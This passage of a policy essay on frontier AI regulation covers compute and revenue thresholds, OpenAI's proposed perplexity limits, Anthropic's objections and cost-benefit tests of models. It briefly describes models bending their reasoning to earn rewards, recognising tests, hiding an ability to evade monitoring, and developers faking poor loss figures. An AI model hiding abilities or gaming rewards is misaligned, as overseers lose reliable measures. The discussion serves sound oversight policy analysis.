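The size test alone would cover the carmaker, which has no general-purpose model and which other safety rules already regulate. The compute test alone would cover the start-up. Requiring both tests excludes these two companies but still covers the large lab, which would escape a threshold of 10^26.

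As in California, though, adding a second condition can only remove developers from the class. The combined rule would miss the start-up's model even if it were dangerous. It would also miss a large company that distils all its models and keeps each just under 10^25, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover that company. Congress could cover it too by dropping the compute test for developers with very large research budgets and exempting those that build only specialised systems.

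### Three developers who might call the rule unfair

The pension and insurance cases suggested asking whether members of a group chose the trait that defines it, whether the trait causes the harm, whether members can prove they are exceptions, and whether the burden falls on those already worse off. The answers differ a good deal among developers.

It is reasonable to include a large developer in the class even if it spends far more on safety than its competitors, because it chose to train big models and compute helps make them capable of harm. But its safety spending can't get it out of the class. The June framework has no procedure like Europe's for arguing that a model doesn't belong, and even the European Commission would not count safeguards as a reason. The developer is like a careful young driver paying the rate for reckless ones. But $5 million is little to a company with billions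 in revenue, so its complaint is stronger as an argument about incentives than as one about justice.

A small firm with a highly capable model is in the opposite position. It benefits from being misclassified, while the people its model might harm bear the risk. Revenue has some causal connection with harm, but a stolen model could be dangerous even if it had sold poorly. The framework has no equivalent of European designation, so no official could add the firm to the class. If the firm can't afford testing, helping it pay is better than leaving a dangerous model untested. Anthropic suggests that governments or a pooled industry fund pay for independent evaluators, and either could also pay for tests of small firms' models.

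Developers that publish their models' parameters are harder to judge. They chose to publish, and publication directly increases the risk. A revenue test can misclassify such a company as small, because it may earn little from a model it gives away even if millions of people use it. Restricting access to a model already in use, one of the framework's remedies, would also come too late once the parameters are public.

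Yet publishing models openly has large benefits for researchers, small companies and people who could never afford to train a model. Arnold and Bernardo think current open models are clearly beneficial on balance. They suggest that a law might exempt these models until officials show that they materially increase a particular risk, that milder restrictions would not be enough, and that the proposed restriction is narrow. This puts the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of the European presumption. It is a sensible default for models with modest abilities. Developers of the most capable models should have to test them for dangerous abilities, with the safeguards removed, before publication, because later evidence cannot change what people have already downloaded.

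### Whether equal duties discourage extra care

If every developer in a class has the same duties, the regulator doesn't reward one that becomes safer than the rest. This doesn't by itself reduce the incentive to take care, because lawsuits and lost customers still cost as much as they did before the law. The incentive could fall if customers came to regard compliance as proof that all the models were equally safe, because unusually good safeguards would then be less help in winning business.

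Under the June framework, an evaluator would publish its view of each developer's risk report and explain where it disagreed, so customers could compare companies that had identical duties. Insurance premiums provide no such information about individual members of a class. The comparison would be much less useful with the self-certified evaluators in the October draft, since a developer could choose one that rarely disagreed with it.

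The framework is partly experience-rated, because fines rise with repeated violations, but it doesn't reward a good record. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year on extra safeguards that would prevent $6 million of expected harm to others. If lawsuits and lost sales make it bear a tenth of that harm, the safeguards save it only $600,000, so it won't buy them. If the framework also relaxed its duties in return, saving it another $1.5 million a year, its total saving of $2.1 million would exceed the cost of the safeguards. Society would gain as long as the dropped duties would have prevented less than $5.5 million of harm a year.

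Arnold and Bernardo similarly suggest that an individual model might become exempt from some requirements if, after months of use, it had not materially contributed to a particular risk. That could work for fraud, but a clean record is very weak evidence about catastrophes. Rewarding a clean record would also discourage developers from looking for incidents.

Results from standardised outside tests would be a better basis. A developer that did well on them could write one risk report a year instead of two. It should still have to report incidents and protect its models from theft, because without those duties the regulator would have no way to notice when the developer became careless.

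Rewards of this size would influence only developers near the bottom of the size range. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would not change its safety practices to save $1.5 million. A month's delay to its next model would cost it far more, about $333 million if it lost 10% of a month's revenue. If Congress adopted Amodei's waiting period, a shorter wait would be the most effective reward for a good safety record. It would also be the riskiest reward to give by mistake, because the wait is meant to allow time to find dangers that earlier tests missed.

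## Perplexity limits: sorting models by measured ability

The European, Californian and proposed federal rules sort models by the computation used to train them. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit on how well a trained model predicts text it has never seen. Developers would agree not to cross the limit until their safety methods had improved, which goes further than attaching duties to a class of models. Anthropic replied 12 days later with its own figures and several objections.

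### What perplexity measures

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its *loss* on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as p shrinks. *Pretraining loss* is the average over a body of test text, measured before any reinforcement learning. *Perplexity* expresses the same result on another scale:

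perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Suppose a model gave the next four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1.

average loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 4 = 1.15

perplexity = e^1.15 ≈ 3.2

The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 would have a loss of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.2.

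The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those are perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Small differences in perplexity can therefore accompany very large differences in ability.

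### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to say in advance what they must achieve before crossing each one. He expects another set of transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

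His example of an achievement that would let developers continue is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a developer reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. As Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026), that method is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.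 Pachocki's September essay had gone further on enforcement, calling for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

Loss has a large advantage over compute because it reflects the quality of a developer's data and pretraining methods. A developer with unusually good methods can train a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic did, but the model's low loss would still reveal its ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who similarly commented that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Loss also falls gradually during pretraining, so a developer can watch it approach a limit and stop.

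### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to recent internal models, including Mythos Preview (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Loss has also stayed informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

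Kaplan sees three drawbacks in limiting models by perplexity, which is calculated from their loss. The measure misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, developers can shift the figure by changing how they train or test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. On the first point, he compared the losses of OpenAI's models with Anthropic's own index of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Anthropic's index |
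|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Outsiders can't check the index, because most of the hundreds of benchmarks Anthropic added to Epoch AI's method are private. But Ho and colleagues' public scale shows a similar jump from GPT-4o to o1, so there is little doubt the effect is real.

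OpenAI's history also supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. A limit of 0.85 agreed by developers in 2023 would hardly have slowed OpenAI until 2026, when its models' loss began to fall quickly.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their pretraining loss and release date. At a constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A limit might therefore at most halve the pace of progress.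 The true effect would probably be smaller, because companies that could not improve pretraining would put more money and staff into other ways of improving their models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning is his most serious objection, because it means a limit could increase the risk from a model of given ability. A model that learns by earning rewards may learn to earn them in ways its developer did not intend. Pachocki described a similar danger in September, writing that enough training on very hard goals can teach a well-behaved model to bend its reasoning to reach them. He also lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal, and his phrase "other measurements" would allow a limit to cover them.

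In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still favor a limit, provided a reasonable third party administers it. They think pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so they see a perplexity limit as a start. They worry more about methods that companies would discover during the pause but not use. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit rose, and much of the delay would disappear. Limits on chips or compute have a similar problem.

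Kaplan would measure a model's overall ability after all its training, together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Some of these measures are closer to risk than loss is. The ability to evade monitoring is hard to test, though, because a model that is very good at it might hide that ability from the testers.

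### Why two companies' figures don't compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. One company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,700. The first company reports an average loss per token of 0.92 and the second 0.71, so a limit of 0.80 would stop only the second company's model. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

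Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment. But each company also tests on its own code, and some code is easier to predict than other code. Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes of the two curves. The number of tokens still affects those slopes. If both models' total loss on the same passage fell by 130, the first company's average loss per token would fall by 0.10 and the second's by 0.08. Comparing when each curve became steeper is safer than comparing how steep they are.

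Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build one set of test texts for every company. Ivanov's results are encouraging, because he got about the same answer whether he measured loss on web pages, code or other text. It would still be hard to know where to put the limit, because every text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. If the loss that no model can remove is 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of what better models could still remove. If it is 0.30, the same step removes 15%.

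### How a developer could fake a poor result

A developer normally wants its model to do well on tests, so the usual worry is that test answers have leaked into the training data. Under a perplexity limit, the developer would want a worse score. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one.

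A subtler trick would be to move a tenth of the model's probability, at every step, to a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. This would lower every real token's probability by 10% and add −ln(0.9), or 0.105, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then measure 0.865, close to GPT-4.5, and the developer could restore the original probabilities by blocking the meaningless token. An auditor with access to the training code would probably notice this, but honest changes are harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues ask what an auditor should do if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, which might raise the loss for good technical reasons.

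Customers don't choose models by perplexity, so a company loses no sales by reporting a bad figure. Benchmark scores are somewhat harder to understate, because a company that did badly on a regulator's coding test would have to explain why it advertises a much higher score. This doesn't apply to models the company uses only internally.

### Compute, ability and risk as thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest using compute thresholds only as a first filter, and describe two other kinds of threshold. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that should trigger extra safeguards before a company goes ahead. A *risk threshold* directly states how much harm, at what probability, is too much. British nuclear regulators, for example, regard a yearly risk of death to a member of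 the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million.

As a proxy, perplexity lies between compute and ability, but Pachocki would use it to decide whether training may continue, which has much greater consequences than deciding whom to examine. A false positive under a compute filter leads to one unnecessary examination, whereas one under a common perplexity limit could halt the training of a harmless model for as long as the limit lasts.

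| Measure | When a developer knows it | How it can get a low figure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods, distillation | Quality of methods and data, safeguards, users |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Distorted probabilities | Reinforcement learning, tools, safeguards, users |
| Tests of ability | Mostly after training | Poor prompts, no tools | Safeguards, users |
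| Estimates of risk | Last | Optimistic assumptions | Nothing in principle, but the estimates are unreliable |

Tests of dangerous abilities can be expensive. The Frontier Model Forum describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. If 10% would succeed without the model and 20% with it, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The test could also take so long that the developer has a newer model by the time it ends.

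The results of cheaper tests depend heavily on *elicitation*, which means finding the prompts, tools and supporting software that bring out a model's best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* therefore makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of programming, hacking and AI research. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a company had deliberately put too little effort into elicitation. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which Pachocki expects to happen more often. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

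Even a perfect test of ability would leave out a model's users and its safeguards, which Amodei (2026) stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest starting from an acceptable level of risk and working back to the level of ability that would push risk above it. Suppose a government accepts that a model may add a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe each year, and that 20 people a year would try to use the model for an attack.

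| How the company offers the model | Share of attempts that get past its safeguards | Highest acceptable increase in each attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ordinary safeguards | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Free download | 100% | 1 in 200,000 |

The limit on risk is the same, but the capability threshold is 200 times as strict for the free download as for the best-protected model. If 200 people a year tried instead of 20, every threshold in the last column would be ten times as strict. These numbers are invented. Real estimates of how many people would attack and how likely they are to succeed are very rough, so the three writers would let risk estimates inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

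### When a test is worth its price

A life insurer has a similar choice when it decides whether to pay for a medical examination. Say that an examination costs $80, and that 5% of applicants have a hidden illness that adds 4 in 1,000 to their chance of dying in the next year. On a policy that pays $50,000, the illness adds $200 to the insurer's expected cost, or $10 when averaged over all applicants. The insurer should skip the examination. On a policy that pays $1 million, the average is $200, and the examination is worth buying. In general, a test pays if

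cost of the test < share of members it would move × gain from moving each one

Testing models is worthless to a regulator that would require the same safeguards for all of them, just as even an accurate medical examination is worthless to an insurer that would charge the same price whatever the doctor found. Crocker and Snow's work on insurance showed that sorting that costs money can leave everyone worse off.

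A regulator can lower the cost by using compute to decide which models to test. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 20 of them dangerous. A full test costs $1 million and never misses a dangerous model. When a test finds one, the developer adds safeguards that prevent $25 million of expected harm, net of the safeguards' cost. Testing a group of models is therefore worthwhile if more than 1 in 25 (4%) are dangerous.

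| Models the regulator tests | Tests | Cost | Dangerous models found | Missed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 20 | $20 million | 10 | 10 | $230 million |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 100 | $100 million | 16 | 4 | $300 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | 300 | $300 million | 19 | 1 | $175 million |
| All of them | 1,000 | $1 billion | 20 | 0 | −$500 million |

The best threshold is 10^25, although four dangerous models fall below it. Lowering it to 10^24 would cover three of them, but it would cost $200 million, or about $67 million per model, to prevent $25 million of harm from each.

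That result depends on how well compute separates dangerous models from safe ones. The next table keeps the number of models above each threshold the same but changes how the 20 dangerous ones are distributed. It also shows the results if finding a dangerous model prevents $100 million of harm, which makes testing a group worth its cost when more than 1% of its models are dangerous.

| Accuracy of the filter | Dangerous models above 10^26 / 10^25–10^26 / 10^24–10^25 / below 10^24 | Best threshold at $25 million (missed) | Best threshold at $100 million (missed) |
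|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 / 2 / 0 / 0 | 10^26 (2) | 10^25 (0) |
| Fair | 10 / 6 / 3 / 1 | 10^25 (4) | 10^24 (1) |
| Poor | 2 / 3 / 5 / 10 | 10^26 (18) | Test every model (0) |
| None | 2% of every group | Test no models (20) | Test every model (0) |

When the stakes are high, the best threshold falls steadily as the filter gets worse, until the regulator should drop the filter and test every model. When the stakes are lower, the threshold falls at first and then rises again, because dangerous models become so thinly spread that most tests are wasted. So an official who learns that compute is a worse proxy than expected can't conclude that the threshold should be lower. The right change depends on whether the average model is dangerous enough to justify a test without a filter.

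Real tests miss some dangerous models, often because of poor elicitation. If the full test caught only four in five, a regulator with the fair filter and the lower stakes would find about 13 dangerous models above 10^25 instead of 16, and its net benefit would fall from $300 million to $220 million. It could therefore justify spending up to $800,000 more on each of the 100 tests if that made them reliable.

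Regulators could also use pretraining loss to choose which models to test, a much less demanding use than setting a limit on all development. Developers already measure loss, and the figure is available before reinforcement learning begins. If using loss alongside compute improved the filter in the example from poor to fair, the net benefit at the lower stakes would rise from $30 million to $300 million. A regulator could then spend up to $270,000 per model on common test texts and audits before the cost exceeded the gain. It would need another way to find models like o3, whose loss was no better than that of much weaker models. For this, it could ask developers to report how much reinforcement learning they had done.
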